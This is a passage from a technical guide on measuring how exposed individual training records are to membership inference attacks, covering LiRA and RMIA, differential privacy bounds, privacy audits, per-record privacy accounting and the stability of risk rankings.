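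The scores match LiRA's results more closely than those of other attacks. When Dorseuil and colleagues used RMIA to decide which records were exposed, the scores' recall was lower, especially for regression models, but still higher than the loss's recall in every case. They attribute the lower recall to RMIA's focus on replacing a record rather than removing it. The results hardly depend on whether exposure is defined by ASR or the true positive rate. When it was defined by the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, the Newton step's recall on CIFAR-10 was 67.0%.

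### Scores without error rates

None of these scores measures how often an attacker would be right. An LT-IQR of 1.8 or a Newton-step score of 0.2 doesn't translate into a true or false positive rate, except in cases as simple as the linear regression above. Ranking examples by any of these scores always produces a top 1%, even if the model leaks nothing. SHAPr has a natural threshold at zero, but that threshold separates useful records from harmful ones, and the false positive rate of an attack on either group is unknown. Pollock and colleagues acknowledge that their score lacks a principled threshold and that developers may have to rely on the ranking.

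Scores from different models are not comparable either. Pollock and colleagues suggest that the average LT-IQR could indicate a model's overall risk, since it was highest on CIFAR-100, where LiRA identified the most members. But the pattern did not hold within CIFAR-10, where a small network had an average of 0.64 and LiRA identified 5.4% of its members, while a larger one had an average of 0.37 and LiRA identified 8.6%.

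*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* estimates how many records are exposed, but not which ones. For image classifiers, the developer finds the loss that only 0.1% of members exceed and calculates the share of non-members above it. Across ten architectures and four data sets, this share predicted LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. For five language models with up to a billion parameters, the AUC of the loss attack was the better predictor, with an error of 1.8 points. Both predictions depend on a line fitted to models that the researchers had already attacked with LiRA. When they fitted the line for image classifiers with one data set left out at a time, the error rose to 6.4 points.

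A developer could use the estimated number to decide how many of the top-ranked records to flag. On the CIFAR-10 network where LiRA recognised 9.7% of members, that would be about the top 10% by LT-IQR. Only 62% of those records were vulnerable to at least one of the three attacks that Pollock and colleagues ran.

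## Relate per-sample measurements to differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome of training, and a "member" verdict from an attacker is one such outcome. Take a data set D that contains record A, and a data set D′ that is the same except that record A is missing. Let S be the set of trained models for which the attacker answers "member". The probability that training on D produces a model in S is the true positive rate (TPR), and the probability that training on D′ does so is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition of (ε, δ)-DP then becomes

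TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The definition also applies with D and D′ swapped, and to the models for which the attacker answers "non-member". This gives a limit on the share of correct "non-member" guesses:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

### What a guarantee allows an attacker

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker with an FPR of 0.1% can have a TPR of at most 0.27%. Blind guessing gives a TPR of 0.1%, so the attacker gains very little.

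The attack success rate (ASR) is highest where both limits apply at once, at an FPR of 1/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 1, this is an FPR of 26.9% and a TPR of 73.1%, so

ASR ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε) = 73.1%

The area under the curve (AUC) has the same maximum, 0.731. The highest ROC curve that the guarantee allows is a straight line from the bottom left corner to the point with false positive rate a = 0.269 and true positive rate b = 0.731, followed by a straight line to the top right corner. The area under it is ½ab + ½b(1 + b), which equals b because a + b = 1.

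| ε (δ = 0) | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest ASR and AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 55% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so the guarantee hardly constrains an attacker who accepts more than one false positive in about 3,000 models. It still limits the TPR to 30% at an FPR of 0.01% and to 3% at an FPR of 0.001%.

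Checking only a record's ASR against a differential privacy guarantee can miss a violation. Record A's ASR of 84.1% is below the 88.1% allowed at ε = 2, but its TPR of 37% at an FPR of 1% is five times the 7.4% allowed. Training with ε = 2 and a small δ therefore could not have produced its curves.

The parameter δ matters most for records that leak completely but rarely. If a model memorises a record in 2% of the runs that include it, an attacker can reach a TPR of 2% at an FPR of zero. Differential privacy limits the TPR to δ when the FPR is zero, so the guarantee cannot hold for this record at any ε unless δ is at least 0.02.

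The limits apply to one record. If a person contributed k records, applying the definition k times replaces ε with kε. At ε = 1, the highest possible AUC rises from 73.1% for one record to 95.3% for three, which is how patients in the study by Knolle and colleagues could exceed the single-record limit.

### Trade-off functions and Gaussian differential privacy

The parameters ε and δ limit the ROC curve with straight lines, but the curves of noisy training procedures are usually smooth. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, therefore use a whole curve as the privacy guarantee. For two probability distributions P and Q, they define the trade-off function T(P, Q)(α) as the lowest false negative rate of any test with a false positive rate of at most α. Since the false negative rate is 1 − TPR, this is the best possible ROC curve turned upside down. A training procedure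 M satisfies f-DP if, for all data sets D and D′ that differ in one record,

T(M(D), M(D′)) ≥ f

Ordinary (ε, δ)-DP is the special case where f(α) is the largest of 0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α and e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α).

Gaussian differential privacy uses the trade-off function of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ. Under μ-Gaussian DP, detecting any record is at least as hard as telling from a single draw which of these two distributions it came from. In terms of the two rates,

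TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

This is the formula for the TPR of a record with separation d, with μ in place of d. The separation d describes one record's measured curves, and μ is an upper limit on d for every record in every data set.

If a procedure adds normal noise to a number, μ is the largest change one record can make to the number, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically non-private, because an attacker can then get both error rates down to 7%. At μ = 6, an attacker can get both down to 0.1%. Record A's separation of 2, with error rates of 16%, lies between the borderline and non-private cases.

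Gaussian DP suits training because training adds noise over many steps. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem showing that the combined guarantee of many private steps approaches Gaussian DP. In one of their examples, the approximation was very close for ten steps, while the best (ε, δ) description was much looser. If a single record has a guarantee of μ, a group of k records has a guarantee of kμ.

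### What record A implies about ε

Rearranging the limit on the TPR gives the smallest ε that is compatible with a measured pair of rates:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Record A's curves give a different value at every threshold:

| FPR | TPR | Smallest ε at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 37% | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 4.9 |
| 0.01% | 4.3% | 6.1 |
| 0.0001% | 0.3% | 8.0 |

These values do not conflict, because each is only a lower limit on ε. However, no finite ε satisfies every such limit, because record A's likelihood ratio, exp(2(s − 2)), grows without bound as the score s rises. An attacker who acts only on ever higher scores can therefore become ever more certain.

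A small δ solves this by ignoring very rare, very revealing models. For μ-Gaussian DP, Dong and colleagues give the exact conversion:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

With μ = 2, it gives:

| ε | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.683 | 0.332 | 0.085 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |

At ε = 0, δ equals the attacker's advantage of 0.68. At ε = 10, δ is only about 10⁻⁵, because the likelihood ratio exceeds e^10 only for scores above 7. Such scores are more than four standard deviations above record A's IN mean and occur in about 3 of 100,000 models trained on the record. An ε for record A therefore means little without its δ, whereas μ = 2 determines every pair of ε and δ in the table.

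The ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ also depends on parts of the bell curves where an evaluator has no data. With 200 models, the 95% interval for d corresponds to an ε between about 8 and 12. The assumed shape matters even more. If record A's scores followed logistic curves with the same separation, the likelihood ratio could never exceed e^3.6, so ε = 3.6 would be enough even at δ = 0. The lower limits from counted rates do not depend on an assumed shape, so they are safer to report.

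None of these values is a guarantee, since a better attack might separate record A's models more clearly. The conversion can only disprove a claimed guarantee, and here it shows that this training procedure does not satisfy DP with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

### Auditing a training procedure

A privacy audit uses the same reasoning to test a procedure with a proven guarantee. The proof gives an upper limit on ε, and the audit gives a lower one. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) explain in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* that the mathematical analysis is tight if the limits are close together, and that the proof or the code contains an error if the lower limit is above the upper one.

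An audit with many training runs works as follows:

1. Choose a data set and a record, usually a canary.
2. Train many models, about half of them with the record.
3. Attack each model with a threshold chosen in advance, and count the false positives and false negatives.
4. Calculate the highest plausible values of both error rates with the Clopper-Pearson interval.
5. Convert these values into a lower limit on ε.

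Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, give the formula for the last step. With FPR⁺ and FNR⁺ as the upper ends of the intervals for the two error rates, the lower limit is the larger of

ln((1 − δ − FNR⁺) / FPR⁺) and ln((1 − δ − FPR⁺) / FNR⁺)

or zero if both are negative.

Confidence intervals can greatly reduce the lower limit on ε. Suppose an auditor trains 100 models with record A and 100 without it. With 16 errors of each kind, the false positive and false negative rates could both be as high as 24.7%, and the lower limit falls from 1.7 to 1.1. With a stricter threshold that gives one false positive and 37 true positives, it falls from 3.6 to 1.6. With 10,000 models of each kind and a threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, it falls from 4.9 to about 4.3.

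Even a perfect attack on 200 models, half of them trained with the record, would only show that ε is at least 3.3, because the true FPR could be as high as 3.6% and still produce no false positives in the 100 models trained without it. Showing that ε is at least 8 by counting errors would take about 11,000 models trained with the record and 11,000 without it.

A low measured risk is weak evidence of privacy, since the attack may be poor or the record badly chosen. But the proven limit can be far too pessimistic. For the DP-SGD version that Aerni and colleagues tuned for 88% accuracy, the proven upper bound on ε was above 3,000, while the rates measured on canaries imply only that ε is at least 3.3. The true value could be anywhere between these figures, so the experiment supports using this training method as a practical defence but gives no assurance against better attacks.

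Audits are more conclusive when they find an error. Xiang and colleagues tested a published variant of DP-SGD that divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it, rather than after. One record could then change the update far more than the developers assumed, so the added noise was much too weak. The audit detected the error at every claimed privacy level they tested.

### Audits with a single training run

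Training thousands of models is impractical for large networks, so Steinke and colleagues audit many canaries at once. They include or exclude each canary by a coin flip, then train one model and score all the canaries. They guess "member" for the highest scores and "non-member" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.

Under DP with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). Guesses about canaries in the same model are not independent, but Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to be high than if the guesses were independent. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the best estimate of ε is ln(90/10) ≈ 2.2, and the lower limit at 95% confidence is 1.6.

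In a test of the method on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with a proven ε of 4, an auditor who could see the model after every training step showed that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, show that part of this gap is unavoidable. Audits with many runs get arbitrarily close to the true ε if the auditor chooses the best data sets and attack. A single run can miss a complete lack of privacy, as three simple procedures show. None of them satisfies DP for any finite ε:

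- **One published record.** The procedure publishes one training record chosen at random. The auditor learns about that record but nothing about the others, so the share of correct guesses approaches 50% as the number of guesses grows.
- **All or nothing.** The procedure publishes the whole data set with probability p and otherwise nothing. The expected share of correct guesses is ½ + p/2, or 51% if p is 2%.
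- **Mixed records.** Each record is 0 or 1, and the procedure publishes only whether the sum is odd or even. An attacker who knows all the other records can work out the last one, but an auditor who has to guess several unknown records does no better than chance.

Keinan and colleagues prove that these three problems account for the whole gap: exposure limited to a few records, rare revealing outputs, and interference between records. Being allowed to skip guesses about some records reduces only the first problem.

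They then simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 parameters, 100 steps and ε = 2. Each canary's gradient affected only one parameter, and the auditor made 100 guesses. The average lower limit on ε was 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight. If every guess had been as accurate as ε = 2 allows, about 88 would have been right and the limit would have been about 1.5. A low result from a one-run audit is therefore poor evidence that a procedure is more private than its proof guarantees.

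Xiang and colleagues reach similar conclusions by treating each coin flip as a bit sent through a noisy channel. They argue that a one-run audit needs many canaries and at least as many independent sources of noise. An auditor can assign each of 10,000 canaries to its own sum if a procedure publishes 10,000 noisy sums, but if it publishes only ten, the canaries share noise and the auditor has to run the procedure many times. They also replace ε and δ with trade-off functions, and their lower bounds almost reach the true value for numbers published with Gaussian noise. For DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, their bounds were higher than those from the method of Steinke and colleagues but below the proven upper bound.

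Xiang and colleagues recommend avoiding all interference between canaries that share parameters, while Keinan and colleagues got their best result with eight canaries per parameter. They probably differ because of whether the auditor can skip guesses. Xiang and colleagues assume the auditor must guess every canary, so interference only does harm. An auditor who can skip most canaries benefits from having more to choose from. Keinan and colleagues also propose telling the auditor the correct answer after each guess, which makes later guesses easier. In a simulation with one training step, the standard audit got worse beyond five canaries per parameter, while this version kept improving.

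One-run audits are useful for checking a training procedure, but they can't replace shadow models for measuring record A's risk, because a single run gives only one guess about that record.

### Why a measured rate is not a DP parameter

The definition of DP fixes two data sets that differ in one record, so its probabilities come only from the randomness of training. It takes the worst case over all such pairs. The TPR and FPR from shadow models describe one record, and they usually average over random choices of the other records as well as the randomness of training.

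A measured rate can still disprove a guarantee, because if the limit TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ holds for every data set, it also holds for the average TPR and FPR over data sets. Xiang and colleagues prove more generally, for trade-off functions, that mixing several pairs of distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart than the guarantee for each pair allows. Drawing training sets from one finite pool produces narrow curves, which Jälkö and colleagues correct for when they estimate the risk over a whole population. An auditor does not need the correction, because the guarantee also covers sets drawn from the pool.

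The reverse does not work, because averaging can hide nearly all of the worst case. Take the published mean of 100 values between 0 and 100, with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05. One person's value is 70, and the mean of the other 99 is 50. The same publication then has several very different privacy figures:

| What the figure covers | Separation | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
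| Any value in any data set (DP) | 20 | 284 |
| The value 70 in any data set (individual DP) | 14 | 157 |
| The value 70 with these 99 others (per-instance DP) | 4 | 24 |
| The value 70 with 99 random others (shadow models) | 0.97 | 4.2 |

The last row again assumes that the other values vary with a standard deviation of 2. For an attacker who knows those values, the separation is 4, as in the row above, so it would be dangerous to publish an ε of 4.2 as a guarantee.

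### Upper limits for one record

Attacks can give only a lower bound on a record's exposure. To get an upper bound, researchers have adapted the proofs behind differential privacy to single records.

Wang (2017), in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, keeps the definition of DP but applies it to one fixed data set and one fixed record. The result is an ε for each combination, and the largest over all combinations is the ordinary ε. For linear regression with suitably shaped normal noise, the separation is

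d = |e| · √h′ / σ

Here e is the model's error on the record after training on it, h′ is the record's leverage relative to the other records, and σ sets the noise level. Dorseuil and colleagues use this same error and leverage to rank records without shadow models.

Per-instance ε varies widely between records for the line through the origin with a slope of 0.5, a sum of squared x values of 100 and noise of 0.01. A record at x = 3 and y = 1.5 lies on the line and has an ε of 0. A record at x = 1 and y = −0.5 has an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and one at x = 3 and y = −1.5 has an ε of about 90.

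In a simulated regression, Wang found that the per-instance ε of everyone in the data set was less than a tenth of the ordinary ε. For the worst-case person who could be added to the data set, it was a sixth. Much of the ordinary ε therefore reflected possible people who were not in the data set. Wang gives the example of a town that publishes its average household income with a little noise. The figure would reveal that the richest person in the world does not live there, but that person is unlikely to object.

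Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, fix the record but allow any data set, and follow the record's privacy loss through training. They measure the loss with Rényi differential privacy, in which the losses of successive steps add up. In a step that adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the sum of all gradients, a record with gradient g has a loss of

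α · ‖g‖² / (2σ²)

where α is the order of the Rényi divergence. Standard accounting replaces ‖g‖ with the clipping limit for every record.

Suppose training takes 100 such steps with a clipping limit of 1 and σ = 10. Standard accounting gives a total of α/2, the same as for a single publication with μ = 1, so ε is about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A record whose gradient has length 0.25 at every step has one sixteenth of that total, so its μ is 0.25 and its ε is about 0.9 at the same δ.

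A record's gradient depends on the results of earlier steps, but the usual rules for adding up losses require each step's loss to be fixed in advance. Feldman and Zrnic prove that the sum remains valid as long as it never exceeds a limit set beforehand. Their filter enforces the limit by dropping a record from training once its next step would exceed it. In the example, the record with short gradients could be used in 1,600 steps instead of 100. Everyone still has the same formal guarantee, and the model can learn for longer from records that leak little information.

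Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, report a separate ε for each record instead. Their ε applies to the sequence of models that a particular training run actually produced. Their method runs alongside DP-SGD without changing it:

1. Calculate the length of each record's gradient and cap it at the clipping limit.
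2. Calculate the Rényi divergence between an update without the record and one that includes it with the usual sampling probability.
3. Add the divergence to the record's total.
4. After training, convert each total into an ε at the chosen δ.

Calculating every gradient at every step would take too long, so Yu and colleagues update the gradient lengths only occasionally and round them. Most records had a much lower ε than the worst-case guarantee. Records with a higher loss at the end of training tended to have a higher ε, so the groups for which the models were least accurate also had the weakest privacy. On CIFAR-10, the average ε of the class with the lowest test accuracy was 44.2% higher than that of the class with the highest. In a model that predicted gender from photographs of faces, the average ε was 35.1% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the one with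 the highest.

These upper limits are not directly comparable with shadow-model results. A per-instance ε describes one data set, and a record can be more exposed in others, so its average exposure over shadow models may exceed that limit. Yu and colleagues also assume an attacker who sees every intermediate model, whereas someone with only the final model may learn much less.

### An individual ε can reveal data

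The ordinary ε is the same for everyone and can be public, but an individual ε depends on the record, so publishing it can reveal information about that record. In the example of the published mean, an individual ε of 24 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a separation of 4, so the person's value is 20 away from the mean of the others. Anyone who knows the other 99 values could conclude that it is either 30 or 70. Without the individual ε, they could only estimate the value from the noisy mean, with a standard deviation of 5.

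Feldman and Zrnic point out that a limit on one person's loss is not a formal guarantee by itself. Their filter avoids the problem because it enforces the same limit for everyone and never publishes the individual totals. Wang recommends that data holders keep per-instance values confidential, even from the people who contributed the data, because each value also depends on everyone else's records. He also warns against choosing the noise level to reach a target per-instance ε, since it would then depend on the data and the original calculation would no longer apply.

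## Choose a metric and check its ranking

Once a developer has the IN and OUT scores, they must choose a metric to rank the records by, and the choice can reverse the order. Two more invented records, B and C, illustrate this. In 5% of the training runs that include record B, the model memorises it and gives it a score that no OUT model reaches. In the other 95%, its scores look like OUT scores. Record C leaks a little in every run, and its IN and OUT scores follow bell curves separated by d = 0.2.

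| Metric | Record B | Record C | Ranked as more exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 52.5% | 54.0% | C |
| AUC | 0.525 | 0.556 | C |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 6% | 1.7% | B |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 5.1% | 0.19% | B |

The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 12%. An attacker who must guess for every model, and for whom a false alarm is as bad as a missed member, does slightly better against record C, but an attacker who can guess only when the evidence is strong does far better against record B. At an FPR of 0.1%, with members and non-members equally common, a guess of "member" is right 98% of the time for record B and 66% for record C, so record B seems the more serious case.

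Record B is also easier to notice than record C. With 200 shadow models, record B's leak would appear in about five of the 100 IN models, and there is only a 0.6% chance that it would appear in none. The standard error of d is 0.14, so an evaluator could hardly tell record C from a record that leaks nothing.

The ranking can even depend on how the evaluator calculates a single metric. Suppose record B's leaked scores lie six OUT standard deviations above the OUT mean, so that its IN scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.65 in the same units. The AUC formula for bell curves of unequal width gives 0.562, which ranks B slightly above record C, but counting gives 0.525, which ranks it below. Training on a record usually narrows the spread of its scores, so IN scores that spread much more widely than the OUT scores are a warning that the formula may mislead. An evaluator should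 plot the scores before trusting any formula.

### A metric for each purpose

| Purpose | Metric | Cost | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening a data set | Loss history (LT-IQR) or Newton-step score | One training run | The score ranks records roughly as an attack would | Misses many exposed records and gives no error rate |
| Reporting the worst case | Record-level TPR at 1% FPR, beside the ASR | 200 models or more, then a fresh batch for the top records | The scores fit bell curves, or the evaluator has enough models to count | The highest estimate is partly luck |
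| Comparing defences | TPR at 0.1% FPR on canaries | About 64 models per defence | The canaries are as exposed as the worst real record | Canaries that suit one training method miss leaks in another |
| Checking a DP claim | Lower limit on ε from counted errors | Thousands of models, or one run with many canaries | The auditor fixed the attack's threshold in advance | A low limit looks like evidence of privacy |
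| Judging reconstruction | FIL or dFIL | One fit or training run, plus derivatives for each record | The developer added noise, and the attacker knows little beforehand | Misses membership risk, for example after clipping |

Ranking examples by membership risk is a poor substitute for ranking them by reconstruction risk. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, a later version of their study of more than 4,000 models, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) took the 1,000 training passages that LiRA most easily identified as members in a 140-million-parameter model. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and measured how likely it was to continue with the next 50. They found no correlation between how easily LiRA identified a passage and how likely the model was to reproduce it.

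### What a "member" verdict is worth

The attacker also cares about precision, which is also called positive predictive value (PPV). If a share π of the candidates are members,

PPV = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The formula is easier to use as odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The first factor is what the attacker believed beforehand, and the second is what the model adds. For record A, with a separation of 2:

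| FPR | TPR | TPR / FPR | PPV at π = 50% | PPV at π = 10% | PPV at π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 37 | 97% | 81% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 138 | 99.3% | 94% | 58% |
| 0.01% | 4.3% | 428 | 99.8% | 98% | 81% |

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer ask for 95% precision in their critical review. If one candidate in ten is a member, the TPR has to be at least 171 times the FPR to reach that precision. An attacker can achieve this for record A with an FPR below about 0.065%, but then recognises only about one in nine of the models trained on the record. If one candidate in 100 is a member, the TPR has to be at least 1,881 times the FPR.

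The share π depends on how the attacker picks candidates, which a developer cannot know. It is very low for someone who tests every resident of a city against a hospital's model, and much higher for someone who already knows that a person was treated at that hospital. It is therefore safer to publish the TPR and FPR, and to give the precision at several values of π.

Low precision also leaves some risk. A verdict that is right 27% of the time has raised the attacker's suspicion from 1% to 27%.

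### LiRA with more careful training

Jebreel and colleagues included these points in a larger test of LiRA. They argue that most evaluations make the attack look better than it is, because the tested models overfit and the evaluator sets the threshold with the target's own members, which an outside attacker could not do. Evaluators also assume that half of the candidates are members, and rarely check whether repeating the attack finds the same records.

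The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (pictures of German traffic signs) and Purchase-100 (shopping records). For each training recipe, 256 models were trained on random halves of the data, and each was attacked in turn using the others as shadow models.

The first recipe copied the original LiRA experiments. Another added measures against overfitting. For pictures, these were rotation, colour changes and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion. It also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small. For pictures, a final recipe took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for five epochs with similar measures. The loss ratio in the table is the average test loss divided by the average training loss.

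| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Against overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pretrained as well | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | Original | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.27% |
| Traffic signs | Both | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.11% |
| Shopping records | Original | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
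| Shopping records | Against overfitting | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

Leakage fell in every case, with little or no loss of accuracy. The pretrained network had a different architecture, so Jebreel and colleagues also pretrained the smaller network they had used for CIFAR-10. Its TPR was 0.8%, compared with 2.7% without pretraining, so most of the improvement probably came from pretraining.

Across 41 training configurations, the loss ratio had a rank correlation of 0.78 with LiRA's TPR. The paper suggests the ratio as a simple way to monitor a model without running an attack. It is only a rough guide, since the original CIFAR-10 models had a ratio of 71 but leaked less than the CIFAR-100 models with a ratio of 10.

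The measures against overfitting lowered the average risk on CIFAR-10 considerably, but a few records stayed exposed, and the lower average does not reflect the risk to them. With the threshold set for an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA recognised about 120 pictures (roughly one in 400) per batch of 256 models in at least half of the models trained on them, without a false alarm in any of the 128 models trained without them.

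**Thresholds from shadow models.** An outside attacker has to set the threshold without seeing the target's labelled members. Jebreel and colleagues calculated a threshold on each of the other 255 models and used the median. For CIFAR-10, they then measured the FPR that the threshold really gave on the target and the resulting precision:

| Training | Intended FPR | Actual FPR | TPR | PPV at π = 10% | PPV at π = 1% |
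|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001% | 0.002% | 4.0% | 99.5% | 95% |
| Against overfitting | 0.001% | 0.033% | 0.22% | 91% | 67% |
| Pretrained as well | 0.001% | 0.017% | 0.08% | 71% | 49% |
| Original | 0.1% | 0.10% | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| Against overfitting | 0.1% | 0.19% | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
| Pretrained as well | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.56% | 37% | 5% |

Setting the threshold on the target itself at an intended FPR of 0.001% gave 100% precision for every recipe and every π. The method guarantees this result, because each target has 25,000 non-members and 0.001% of 25,000 is a quarter of a record, so the threshold has to lie above every non-member's score. Perfect precision at such a low FPR is a reason to check how the threshold was set.

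Jebreel and colleagues attribute the lower precision mainly to thresholds that transfer badly between models. That may overstate the problem in the second row, where the actual FPR averaged 0.033% with a standard deviation of 0.466%. A single faulty model with an FPR of about 7.5% would explain both figures. For a typical model, precision probably fell because the attack recognised so few members. Using one shared spread for all records, instead of one per record, kept the actual FPR at 0.002% and raised the precision at π = 10% from 91% to 97%.

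### Which records come out on top

A developer who wants to protect the most exposed records needs a list that stays similar when the measurement is repeated. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 12 times on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and different random seeds. They put a picture on a run's list if LiRA, at an FPR of 0.001%, identified it as a training example in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. Overlap here is the number of pictures on every list divided by the number on at least one list.

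Two runs shared about 950 of 2,140 pictures, an overlap of 50%. All 12 runs shared 367 of 4,833, an overlap of 7.6%. Adding four runs with a different batch size, augmentation, architecture or pretraining reduced the overlap to 2.5%. Four different pictures ranked first across the 12 identical runs, and no picture ranked first in more than five.

They conclude that vulnerability is not simply an intrinsic property of a record, which is right when the architecture or training recipe changes. But the 12 identical runs used the same data and training procedure, so each picture's true exposure was the same every time. The lists differed because estimates of rare events from 256 models are imprecise, and a cutoff turns small errors into different lists. A picture that LiRA detects in 1% of the models trained on it has a 72% chance of appearing on any one run's list, but only a 2% chance of appearing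 on all 12.

Rankings were steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. Jebreel and colleagues ranked pictures by the median log-likelihood ratio over each picture's IN models minus the median over its OUT models.

| Part of the ranking | Pictures | Average overlap of two runs | Overlap of all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 50 | 36% | 3.8% |
| Top 1% | 500 | 50% | 12% |
| Top 10% | 5,000 | 72% | 34% |

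The runs disagreed mostly about pictures close to the cutoff. Of the pictures that were in one run's top 1% but not in another's, 70% were in the other run's top 3% and 90% were in its top 6%. Choosing the top 2.24% by rank gave 368 pictures common to all 12 runs, about the same as the thresholded lists. But only 2,280 pictures appeared on at least one of the ranked lists, compared with 4,833 for the thresholded lists.

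A developer who wants to protect the 1% most exposed records should therefore select perhaps 5%, or average the scores from several batches of models. One batch of 256 small CIFAR-10 models took 29 hours on a single consumer graphics card, so averaging 12 batches would take about two weeks.

### Different attacks find different members

The lists also depend on the attack. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven attacks, including LiRA, attack R and the loss threshold. It built each attack six times with different random seeds, keeping the target model and the attacker's data fixed. At an FPR of 10%, the members recognised by two versions of the same attack overlapped by less than 40% on average. The loss threshold was the exception, since it involves no randomness and always gives the same answer.

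Jebreel and colleagues cite this result for an FPR of 0.1%, but it applies to an FPR of 10%. Two attacks that each flagged a random tenth of the members would overlap by about 5%, so the versions agreed far more than they would by chance but still disagreed about most of the members they flagged.

Most of the variation came from how the attacker shuffled and divided the data for the shadow models. Starting the networks from different weights hardly mattered, and using more shadow models helped only a little. Different attacks overlapped even less. For each attack, Wang and colleagues collected the members that every version recognised, and the overlap between these groups was below 10% for most pairs of attacks.

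On CIFAR-10, the best combination of attacks tested had a TPR at 0.1% FPR five times that of the best single attack. A simple union of the results also includes the false positives of every attack version, which limits its usefulness. With six independent versions, each with an FPR of 10%, nearly half of the non-members would be flagged at least once.

Evaluators measuring the risk of a single record should try more than one attack. This takes little extra work, because LiRA, RMIA and attack R can all use the same shadow models. If they report the highest of several results, they should confirm it on fresh models.

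### Unstable verdicts in language models

Hayes and colleagues varied the target model instead. They trained one set of 128 shadow models and 127 target models with 302 million parameters. All the targets trained on the same 500,000 or so passages and differed only in the order of the passages. LiRA's AUC was 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007 across the targets, so the attack looked very stable.

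The verdicts on individual passages were much less so. Hayes and colleagues measured them with the flip rate, the probability that two of the target models lead to different verdicts on the same passage. If a share θ of the models lead to "member", the flip rate is about

2θ(1 − θ)

The measure is 0 when the verdict is always the same and 0.5 when it is evenly split. A passage's verdict was treated as a coin flip if a statistical test could not distinguish θ, the probability of a "member" verdict, from one half. With 127 models, that means between 52 and 75 "member" verdicts. At an FPR of 2%, 18.4% of the members had coin-flip verdicts, compared with 0.03% of the non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, coin-flip passages made up 15.4% of the correct "member" verdicts.

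They argue that such a verdict, even when correct, depends on accidents of training and is not reliable knowledge about membership. That is a fair warning for an attacker with one model, but the passages are still at risk. A member whose verdict is a coin flip has a TPR of about 50%, while the attack flags the average non-member 2% of the time. Hardly any passage is flagged half the time unless it was in the training data. The flip rate therefore measures how predictable the verdict is, and the record-level TPR remains the better measure of exposure.

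The order of the data probably explains part of the instability. In a separate experiment with 140-million-parameter models, passages from late in training were easier to recognise than those from early in training. A passage could therefore leak in the runs where it comes near the end and be forgotten in the others, much like record B. An evaluator who keeps the same data order in every run would miss this effect. Longer passages also tended to be more exposed.

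### Why assume a strong attacker

All of this might suggest that membership attacks exaggerate the danger, as the critical review by Jebreel and colleagues argues. The usual reply is that developers should prepare for the strongest known attack. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* takes this position, arguing that LiRA's TPR at a low FPR tightly estimates the practical risk from such an attack. A standard strong attack also makes audits reproducible and lets researchers track progress as attacks improve. However, it requires so much computation that it quickly becomes impractical for teams that compare many training configurations or routinely retrain their models.

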